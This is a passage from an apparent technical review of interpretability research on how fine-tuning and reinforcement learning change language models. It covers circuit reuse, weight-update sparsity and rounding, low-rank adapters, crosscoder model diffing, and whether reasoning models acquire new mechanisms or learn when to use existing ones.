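The full model could already do each of these single operations, so the unions show that some of its circuits share useful parts. Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the union of the circuits for f and g computes g(f(x)). A union also does not specify which operation comes first, so the connections between the components would have to determine the order.

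### When circuits do not carry over

If a task had only one practical solution, circuits would look alike before and after fine-tuning even if training had rebuilt them from scratch. Xu's comparison of three separately trained models suggests that there are several solutions. In one of the four tasks, the model is given a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something away, and it must name the recipient. Removing attention heads that attend to the preceding token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia but raised it slightly in OLMo. The most important heads in OLMo attended to the giver's name, while those in OLMoE attended to the recipient's.

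No two of the 12 combinations of task and model relied mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree. The resemblance between Llama and its fine-tuned versions therefore probably comes from their shared starting weights, as the reuse view implies.

However, a model may not keep its original circuit if further training changes how it generates text. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions retrained to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. They used only problems that both versions solved and kept the 1,000 strongest edges in each.

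On the task of naming the recipient, the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version, Dream, shared about 320 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.193). Removing these edges reduced accuracy to 28 percent, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92 percent. On the Countdown puzzle, the circuits shared only about 16 edges (an index of 0.008), and their average depth moved from around layer 16 to layer 5. A second pair of models showed a similar shift.

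Kong and colleagues suggest that old circuits survive where a task depends mainly on the preceding text, and change more where the model must use the whole sequence. The retraining changed the data, the objective and the direction information can flow, so the comparison cannot show which of these was responsible. Even where edges were preserved, individual components became less specialised. On the recipient task, a measure of how strongly they favoured particular names fell from 0.90 in Qwen to 0.31 in Dream.

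## If reinforcement learning changes few weights, are the mechanisms left alone?

The result of a circuit comparison depends on how researchers extract the circuits. Comparing weights is simpler, because it only requires subtracting the old values from the new ones. In many models trained with RL, most of these differences are zero, but this doesn't establish that RL leaves existing mechanisms largely alone. Many of the zeros come from rounding, and a small fraction of a model's weights is enough to store a new mechanism.

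### How many weights change

Suppose a model has n weights, with values θ⁰ before a stage of training and θ¹ afterwards. The update sparsity is

sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where ‖ ‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If training changes 2 weights out of 10, the sparsity is 0.8, or 80 percent.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with their versions from before RL. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights had not changed, whereas SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 percent of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of RL. (They define RL broadly and include methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.)

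The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, except in the layers that rescale the residual stream. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that a single step of RL changed 1.12 percent of the weights in Qwen3-4B but also affected almost every matrix. RL therefore does not confine its changes to a few components.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, but froze the weights that had not changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the original RL model. The two models had the same value for 90.5 percent of their weights. In a second experiment, which used DPO, the figure was 94 percent.

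Much of this agreement is automatic because the frozen weights are identical in both models by design. If the first run changed 23 percent of the weights, as in the released version of the mathematics model, the two runs agreed on only about 59 percent of the weights that could change. The experiment shows that RL did not need to change the frozen weights, but every forward pass still uses them, so it does not show that the changed weights could produce the model's behavior without them.

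Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7 percent of the weights. About 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When the data and the training method differed too, the runs shared 59 percent of one run's changed weights and 33 percent of the other's, compared with 23 and 13 percent expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model contains a subnetwork that different kinds of RL partly share.

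### What rounding hides

Released models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so if training changes a weight of that size by 0.000001, the stored value nearly always stays the same. Near 0.0001, the gap is only about 0.0000005, so the same change alters the stored value.

Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examined individual RL steps in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After each step, about 99 percent of the weights still had the same bfloat16 value, although about 99 percent had received a non-zero gradient.

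Their optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, which was 0.000003. A weight near 0.01 has to move about 0.00003 to get from the middle of one rounding interval into the next, which takes around ten steps in the same direction. This is why a full training run changes many more stored weights than a single step does. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight, even though about 99 percent of the differences in the stored bfloat16 weights are zero.

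*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls sparsity a surface effect. It also found a problem with the counting rule used by Mukherjee and colleagues, which treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. That rule missed a change from 0.000001 to 0.000002, even though bfloat16 can represent both values. With a rule that adapts to the size of the weight, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 19 percent.

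The choice of rule can make a large difference. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 percent for DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, using the older tolerance. The corrected figure is 54 percent.

Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to test whether rounding was hiding small changes, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite a study in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

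Rounding can also make other kinds of training look sparse. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes early fine-tuning runs that stored the weights only in bfloat16 and left 77 to 98 percent of them unchanged. In later runs with 32-bit weights, most of which used supervised training rather than RL, at most 0.001 percent stayed the same.

### The three gates

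Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because small changes in the same direction eventually add up to enough to change the stored value. In 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.01 could move by 0.0003, about five times the gap between stored values. Zhu and colleagues use what they call the three-gate theory to explain why most weights do not move this far.

The "KL anchor" limits the size of each step. KL divergence measures how much a model's probabilities for different answers have changed. RL adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model already gives, so one step usually changes the distribution only a little. If the divergence is at most K, and μ is the model's minimum sensitivity to changes in the directions that training uses, then for small steps

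size of weight change ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

Reducing K to a quarter therefore halves the largest possible step.

"Model geometry" influences where the changes go. A pretrained weight matrix amplifies some input directions, called principal directions, much more than others. Changing these tends to disturb the model's behaviour most, so a training step that must keep the disturbance small tends to avoid them. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT rotated the principal directions of a representative layer by more than 10 degrees, while RL rotated them by less than 0.5 degrees.

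Numerical precision determines which weight changes are visible in the stored model. Rounding intervals are finer for small weights, so a change of a given size is more likely to show up in a small weight than in a large one.

To test the role of geometry, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before RL. They rotated the matrices that determine what each attention head copies and how it writes the result, choosing rotations that cancelled out. In one of the layers, they also reordered the heads. These changes did not affect the model's outputs. But after RL, the changed weights in these two layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers remained high.

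The locations of the changes therefore depend on how the network stores a computation, so two models with identical mechanisms can have their updates in different places. This makes a list of changed weights a poor guide to which mechanisms changed. The result is weaker evidence for the geometry gate than it seems, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and so which changes survive rounding.

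### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, such as its own answers. Rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised but uses the model's own answers, left 91 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, and a repeated version left 69 percent unchanged. DPO left 81 percent unchanged in a model already trained on similar data, but only about 8 percent in one that had not been. Removing an explicit KL divergence penalty made little difference (69 against 70 percent).

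This explanation is compatible with much of the three-gate theory, in which the KL anchor does not require an explicit penalty. Training on likely answers can keep weight changes small, and rounding then erases many of them. Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70 percent of the weights in one model as untouched throughout training, but the gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured suggest that most such weights change slightly.

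On-policy distillation helps separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of the reward. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model gives feedback on every token, which is much more detailed than a single reward. Yu and colleagues found that this still left 64 to 83 percent of weights unchanged, so sparse updates don't require a sparse reward. The table shows their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the size of each update as a percentage of the size of the original weights.

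| Training | Size of update (%) | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05 | 83 |
| RL that produced DeepScaleR | 0.07 | 78 |
| Distillation from JustRL | 0.12 | 70 |
| RL that produced JustRL | 0.50 | 35 |
| SFT, matched to JustRL | 0.72 | 29 |
| SFT, matched to DeepScaleR | 0.83 | 27 |

Larger updates leave fewer weights unchanged, whichever method produced them. JustRL's update resembles SFT updates more than it resembles DeepScaleR's. Much of the apparent difference between RL and SFT may therefore come from the size of the update. With the stricter count, Shen and colleagues found 8 percent of weights unchanged after SFT, 52 percent after distillation and 77 percent after RL, so distillation does not always match RL.

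Nor is there any sign that sparse updates go with learning to compose. In the experiment with string functions, rejection fine-tuning taught composition much less well than RL did, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that it can leave just as many weights unchanged. (They used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a more detailed account of why some weights receive larger gradients. For each weight i, they define Fᵢ as the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probability for its own answers. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

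|gᵢ| ≤ A √Fᵢ,

where A depends on the training signal. For example, "tea" and "coffee" are both likely to follow "She drank a cup of". A weight that raises the scores of both words equally hardly changes the choice between them, so it contributes little to F.

To test whether training only the sensitive weights is enough for learning, they selected those weights before RL and froze the rest. Training 0.1 percent of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is still 1.7 million weights, achieved 85 percent of the improvement that full RL gave on mathematics problems, and training 5 percent achieved 99 percent.

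The choice of weights is also somewhat flexible. When Yu and colleagues repeated distillation but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, accuracy on competition problems peaked at 35.1 percent, close to the 35.5 percent from training all the weights. When they updated the same number of randomly chosen weights, accuracy still reached 32.9 percent.

### The same weights can change in different directions

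The overlap between runs might suggest that they strengthen the same circuit. But Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that updates from separate RL runs had almost no direction in common. They calculated the cosine similarity between two updates u and v in each layer,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

and found values close to zero in nearly every layer.

Two runs can change the same weights in different directions. Overlap measures only which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the sign and size of each change. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes the same two by +1 and −1, their overlap is complete but their cosine similarity is zero. Rounding could produce this pattern across a whole model, because changes to small weights would survive it in every run, whatever their direction.

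Wu and colleagues conclude that separate runs reinforce different circuits for the same task. They also merged pairs of models and tested the merged models on grade-school mathematics. Merged RL models were less accurate than the average of their two originals, while merged SFT models were more accurate. But the SFT models started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

However, a cosine similarity near zero does not show that the mechanisms differ. One training run could connect f to g by changing f's output weights, and another by changing g's input weights. Both runs make the same connection, but their updates have a cosine similarity of zero because they change different matrices. The same caution applies to *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), which takes the near-zero similarity between SFT and RL updates as evidence that knowledge and skills occupy separate parts of the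 weight space.

Unrelated changes can also hide a part that two updates share. Suppose the updates are u = s + n₁ and v = s + n₂, where s is the shared part and n₁ and n₂ are unrelated to it and to each other. If s accounts for 5 percent of the squared size of each update, their cosine similarity is only 0.05, but s could still produce most of the improvement. Yu and colleagues found that a small part of an update can be enough. They kept only the strongest 1 percent of directions in a distillation update, scaled them up to the update's original size, and recovered its full benefit. The same procedure did not work for SFT.

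### Updates with a single direction

The rank of an update is the number of directions in which it acts. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates have more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. Altaf shows that this kind of count is not very informative, because random noise scores 99.6 percent and an SFT update 97 percent. The high rank is therefore weak evidence that RL updates affect nearly everything a matrix does. Rounding may also account for much of the high count in one RL model.

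Stable rank gives more weight to the strongest directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of an update's directions, from largest to smallest, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

An update can have nearly full rank and still be dominated by a few directions. For example, an update with one direction of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of only 2. Measured by stable rank, Altaf's SFT update for a small Qwen model was 4.5 times as concentrated as noise.

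RL can also work with only one direction per matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA adapters of rank 1 matched full RL training on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. Such an adapter changes the output of a weight matrix W from Wx to

Wx + b(a·x),

where a and b are vectors. It measures how much of the direction a is present in the input x and adds that amount of b to the output. (The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor.) The adapters contain about 3 million numbers in total, or less than 0.04 percent of the model's 8 billion weights.

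Yet adding the product baᵀ to W changes almost every weight in the matrix, at least before rounding. So a rank-1 update can have an update sparsity close to zero, while the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured have nearly full rank. Changing few weights is different from changing the matrix in few directions, and RL can succeed without doing both.

Thinking Machines attributes the result to how little information RL provides. Training uses about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and each reward gives at most one bit, so the total is at most about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of values in the adapters. This may limit how many unrelated facts RL can teach from its rewards, but a general rule can be new and still very short. For example, the formula that finds each letter of a reversed and doubled string takes only a few symbols.

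Adapters placed only in the attention heads worked less well than adapters placed only in the MLP blocks. If RL only changed which token positions the heads attend to, adapters in the heads should have been enough. But MLP adapters can also reroute information by changing what a block reads from the residual stream, so this result does not show that RL created new operations.

Low-rank training does not always match full training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, trained Qwen3-8B and found that ordinary rank-16 LoRA scored 75.6 percent on a mathematics test, against 78.4 percent for full RL. A version that started from directions chosen to suit RL reached 78 percent while training 0.5 percent as many parameters. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since Thinking Machines tuned it separately for each condition and found that LoRA needed a rate about ten times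 higher than full training did. Raising the rank does not necessarily help, since *Structure Over Scale* reports that RL training can collapse when the rank exceeds a threshold.

### Is a small update too small for a new mechanism?

If only a fifth of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model change, that is still 1.4 billion weights. The networks that Johnston and colleagues trained from scratch on two-step questions had at most 15 million parameters, and the larger ones could hold two copies of every fact they needed. A single new rule might require far fewer weights. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, one neuron in a simple MLP block has about 8,200 input and output weights, roughly 0.0001 percent of 7 billion.

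A more serious objection is that RL changes each weight only slightly. But a small update can have a larger effect if it is concentrated in one direction. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random weights, a random update 0.1 percent of the matrix's size changes a typical output by about 0.1 percent. An update of the same size that acts on only one input direction changes the output for inputs in that direction by about 3 percent. Changes in several layers can add up.

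A small edit can also redirect a whole circuit. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 10 and 12, which puts 88 percent of its attention on the second. If training changes the head so that the first position scores 14, that position gets the 88 percent instead, and every later component that uses the head's output receives different information, even if none of those components' weights change.

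Conversely, a large update can leave a circuit mostly intact. Supervised training could change all of FLoat-7B's weights, but most of Llama's circuit for tracking objects in boxes still worked in it. The number of changed weights is therefore weak evidence about whether a new mechanism has formed.

No study seems to have measured weight updates on a task built to require composition. Research on update sparsity has mostly used mathematics, code and general instruction following, where a model can improve in many ways at once. He et al., Krishnamurthy et al. and Park et al. designed tasks to test composition, but they analysed the models' answers, not their weights.

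The experiment by He and colleagues would be a good place to start, because it trained copies of the same model for equal numbers of steps on either single operations or chains. Researchers could save both copies in 32-bit precision and, where their weights differ, replace those in the single-operation copy with those from the chain-trained copy, one matrix at a time, to see which replacements improve chaining. They could then alter the original components for one operation, as in the test proposed for the grammar model's macros, to see whether the chain still uses them.

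## Do reasoning models gain new operations, or learn when to use old ones?

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain-of-thought before they answer. They solve many problems that their base models (the versions before this training) get wrong, and they often do things that base models rarely do, such as going back to check a result. The training may have taught them new operations, or only when to use operations they already had. Because counting changed weights cannot show which, researchers have turned to model diffing, which compares what happens inside the two models.

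### Comparing two models feature by feature

Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers compare features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning a dictionary of directions, usually thousands, and representing each state of the residual stream as a weighted sum of a few of them. For instance, one direction might stand for a false statement by the user.

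A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It reads the states that both models form on the same text, computes a single set of strengths f₁, f₂, …, and uses them to reconstruct both states:

h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h(tuned) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

(Each sum also includes a constant.) Every feature j therefore has one strength but two directions, one per model. If the feature plays no part in the base model, dⱼ(base) should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

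Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (|dⱼ(tuned)| − |dⱼ(base)|) / max(|dⱼ(tuned)|, |dⱼ(base)|)).

A feature with equal lengths in the two models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.95, and any feature above 0.9 counts as exclusive to the tuned model.

### When a shared feature looks exclusive

This sorting can go badly wrong. The original crosscoders keep their descriptions sparse by adding a penalty during training:

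penalty = Σ fⱼ (|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(tuned)|).

Minder and colleagues identified two resulting errors. If a feature matters less in the base model than in the tuned one, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model still has it. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, each with a direction in only one model, also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a crosscoder can show one feature disappearing and another emerging when the feature hasn't changed.

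One test for these errors measures how well each supposedly exclusive feature can explain the base model's states. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, this test showed that most of the features the original method classed as exclusive to the chat model were not. A different training rule largely solved the problem. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token, so a split feature takes up two of those places instead of one.

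Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Training favours shared features because they reduce reconstruction error for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model and prevents those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features but usually also produced more false positives. Researchers choose in advance how many features to reserve, so the number of exclusive features cannot measure how much two models differ. The paper used the design to compare models from different developers, not a reasoning model with its base.

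A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now activates on different occasions, as Minder and colleagues point out. This limitation matters more here because that distinction is close to the one between learning a new operation and learning when to use an old one.

### Exclusive features in reasoning models

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained crosscoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. The reasoning model had learned by distillation, in this case supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They estimated how much each of 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait", a word that often comes before a correction, and examined the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. These included many features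 exclusive to the reasoning model, especially among those that lowered the probability. Strengthening one feature made the model return to its initial approach, and strengthening another made it express uncertainty.

These features clearly influence how the model reasons, but it is much less certain that they are new. The crosscoders used the original penalty, and Troitskii and colleagues advise caution about the classification because of the errors Minder and colleagues found.

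Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared training methods more directly by training copies of one base model on the same data with either SFT or RL. SFT produced many exclusive features and RL few. Their crosscoders used a similar penalty, though, so the contrast may be partly an artefact. If SFT merely changes the strength of old features more than RL does, the penalty could make more old features look exclusive after SFT.

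Shi and colleagues also found features that were more active in the RL model on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. Strengthening 50 of these features in Qwen3-4B-Base corrected 21 to 38 percent of its wrong answers to these questions, depending on the test. They take this as evidence that the base model already had the necessary knowledge. But the base model had failed all of these questions, so disturbing it could raise its score but not lower it. On a question with four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-7B, where strengthening 16 features corrected 56 percent of the wrong answers on one science test, but only 12.5 percent on another.

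### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate a reasoning model's performance by adding a few vectors to its base model. They argue that if this works, the base model must already be capable of the behaviours the vectors trigger.

The researchers first identified the kinds of step each reasoning model takes. They had the models answer about 12,000 questions from many subjects and averaged the residual stream over each sentence of the answers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. They kept its dictionary very small, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they chose, and allowed at most three features to be active in a sentence, so each feature had to represent a broad type of sentence. Another language model named the types, such as "Problem Decomposition",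 "Performing Calculations" and "Answer Declarations".

They then trained one vector for each category in the base model. They ran the base model on text by the reasoning model and found the positions where its preferred next token differed from the one in the text. At each of these positions, the reasoning model's state determined the category c. Training adjusted the category's vector V(c) so that adding it to the base model's state h would make the base model predict the reasoning model's token:

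h → h + α(h, c) · V(c).

A small extra network computes the strength α from the base model's state. The base model's own weights do not change.

In the resulting hybrid, both models process the problem and the answer so far. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. Otherwise, the reasoning model's state selects a category, and the base model generates the token after receiving that category's vector. Like function vectors, these vectors are too general to contain the answer to a particular problem.

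### Results for nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

The evaluation used three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and 1,000 other problems from the same source as MATH500. The table shows the percentage accuracy on MATH500 and the average percentage recovery across all three sets. The ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) models were trained to reason using only RL.

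| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27 | 36 | 37 | 95 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39 | 55 | 59 | 81 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 64 | 76 | 88 | 62 |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61 | 82 | 96 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 67 | 68 | 93 | −2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32 | 33 | 94 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 63 | 70 | 97 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61 | 66 | 98 | 20 |
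| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 61 | 66 | 98 | 20 |

The average is about 76 percent for the RL models. For the SFT models, Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500, but including the third set lowers it to about 8 percent. The hybrids steered roughly 5 to 12 percent of tokens for the RL models and 12 to 24 percent for the SFT models.

The three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models are the easiest to compare because they share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, the hybrid gained 21 percentage points when it used the RL model's vectors and timing, but only about 5 when it used those of either of the other two models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. This is plausible because RL reinforces the model's own answers, while distillation trains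 it to imitate a teacher that may use steps the model cannot yet perform.

The difference between RL and SFT is large, but each half of the conclusion is less secure. For the two larger RL models, the hybrid closed only 49 to 60 percent of the gap on the two harder sets, so much of the improvement remains unexplained. The team acknowledges that low recovery for SFT models may reflect a weakness of the method. For example, they cut off the training texts at 2,048 tokens, but distilled models tend to write long answers. A similar 7-billion-parameter distilled model averages around 4,000 tokens on MATH500, so the vectors may have had little training on the later parts of these solutions.

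### What the reasoning model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean a type of behaviour, not a circuit. The behaviour is usually not backtracking or checking. For ORZ-32B on MATH500, 37 percent of the steering was towards "Performing Calculations" and another 12 percent towards "Numeric Calculation Steps". If a steering vector makes the base model write a calculation, the base model must be able to calculate, but it may use different components from those the reasoning model uses.

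Some of the gap may also come from differences in the prompts rather than in reasoning skills. The base model was only asked to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to work step by step. Small cues can matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), making Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers to competition problems with "Alright", as its RL-trained version does, recovered 35 percent of the improvement from RL. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its RL-trained version.

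The most serious difficulty is that the hybrid contains the whole reasoning model, which reads the problem and decides when to steer and in which direction. Both decisions affected performance in tests with two of the RL models. The full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap, but steering towards random categories recovered only 20 to 28 percent. Steering at random positions recovered 28 percent for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base. The reasoning model also has to recognise when a result is wrong or a problem should be split into cases. This may take a lot of computation, and the experiment does not measure how much or whether the base model could do it.

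Venhoff and colleagues reply that the steering is too sparse to pass on answers, but sparsity alone does not rule this out. If a hybrid steers 30 of 500 tokens and chooses among ten categories, the positions can carry up to about 164 bits and the categories another 100, while a three-digit answer needs only 10. The base model is unlikely to decode an answer from such a signal, since the vectors represent general categories, but a sequence such as "split into cases, calculate, state the answer" could still give it much of a plan. They also reply that the extra network affects only the strength of the steering and was useless in their tests without the right vectors. This addresses the concern about the extra network but not the one about the reasoning model.

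Zhang and colleagues studied these choices token by token. Their decoder used the RL model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's, and the base model generated the rest. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the RL model's 19.3 percent. The "Alright" opening alone gave 13.2 percent accuracy, and keeping that opening but using the base model's own preferred token at the later points of disagreement gave 14.7 percent. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the RL model's tokens, not just from intervening at the right points.

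Simple rules for when to reflect did not work either. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points typical of the RL model lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent. In correct answers to problems the base model always failed, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words, and under 3 percent were words or prefixes that signal a pause or a second look.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model's confidence indicates where RL changes its predictions most, and that the hard part is choosing the right token there. This seems to contradict the idea that reasoning models mainly learn when to use existing skills. However, a different word can also start a different familiar behaviour, so learning which token to choose can amount to learning when to start that behaviour. As a more direct test, they suggest keeping only the RL model's reflective words, where that model places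 them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

### Signals already present in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for an internal signal that precedes backtracking. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, which had not learned to reason in this way, on text by its distilled version. They then averaged its layer-10 states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted the average state elsewhere in the text:

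v = mean(states before backtracking) − mean(all states).

Adding v to the distilled model's states made it backtrack more. v worked about as well as a vector from the distilled model itself, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. v did not directly raise the score of "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than that word.

Neither vector made the base model backtrack, even though that model already had a relevant signal, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model responds to the signal. Fine-tuning may have connected the signal to an existing ability to backtrack, or it may have created the ability itself. Ward and colleagues describe the change as forming new behavioural circuits from old representations. They studied only one model. The signal can be only part of the mechanism, because it was often present without backtracking.

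In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tested how small a change to the weights could improve reasoning. They trained rank-1 adapters for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The adapters had less than 0.03 percent as many parameters as the model, but training them gave 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from training all the weights. On competition problems, accuracy rose from 23 percent to 50 percent with the adapters and to 60 percent with full training.

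The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so imitating a teacher does not always require a large change, though even a small change can add a new mechanism. Some adapters responded to recognisable things, such as the word "Wait", but attempts to steer the model with their directions were inconclusive. Removing the adapters from the MLP blocks did much more harm than removing those from the attention heads, which is consistent with Thinking Machines' results.

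Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, examined changes in the MLP blocks of another distilled model. They kept each block from the base model and trained a sparse network T to supply what fine-tuning had added:

MLP(tuned)(x) ≈ MLP(base)(x) + T(x).

This method compares what the blocks compute as well as the states they produce, whereas a crosscoder compares only the states. Only about 9 percent of the features in T were clearly related to reasoning behaviour. Another 37 percent responded to technical content, and 48 percent resembled features of ordinary language models.

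Hesitation words such as "wait" depended on 2.5 percent of the features. Removing these features from the reconstructed model shortened its answers by more than half but lowered accuracy on only one of four tests. In one example, the model had found the correct answer, 70, and was about to write "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this to added features that relied mostly on the base model's representations, and found no added features that checked the answer. The added features seemed to trigger the word automatically, although the base model's own blocks might still do some checking.

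The old abilities need not come from pretraining. Some models can switch between a mode with reasoning and one without. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), when developers apply RL in the mode without reasoning, much of the gain comes from reactivating the reasoning mode. In Qwen3-8B, restoring a small part of the RL model's activations to their original values removed most of the gain. This is a clear case of a model learning when to use an existing ability, since earlier training had already taught it to reason at length.

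### Is a rule for when to act a new mechanism?

The best argument that learning when to use old operations amounts to gaining a new one comes from algorithms. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, giving 6. Someone who can already compare and subtract needs to learn only what to subtract from what and when to stop. That rule is the whole algorithm, and they wouldn't learn it just by getting better at comparing and subtracting.

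A model that checks its work at the right time must detect that something may be wrong. If no component of the base model computes this, the trained model performs a new computation, even if every step it writes is of a familiar kind. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" fail, which suggests that good timing depends on the details of the problem.

The opposing argument is that the base model may already compute what the decision requires. Suppose that it has a signal s(x) for how doubtful its current result is, and that it starts a check when

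s(x) > θ.

If RL only lowers the threshold θ, the model checks more often but computes doubt and carries out checks as before. This would be rerouting, because the model uses old components on new occasions. The base model's confidence and the effect of a single opening word both make this account credible. So does the arithmetic experiment in which RL mainly taught a model which of two practised methods suited a problem, although choosing between methods could itself require a new computation.

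Both arguments can be right about different models, because the answer depends on whether the base model already computes s. To find out, researchers could replace the reasoning model in the hybrid with a linear readout of the base model's own states, trained on one set of problems to predict when the reasoning model would steer and towards which category. If the new hybrid kept most of the improvement on other problems, the base model must already have had the information it needed to time its steps, and RL would mainly have taught it to act on that information. If the new hybrid lost the improvement, the timing might require a new computation, or the base model might hold the information in a form that a linear readout cannot recover. Adding layers to the readout could help distinguish these possibilities, but a large enough readout could learn the missing computation itself.

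## Is the distinction well defined when circuits share the same neurons and weights?

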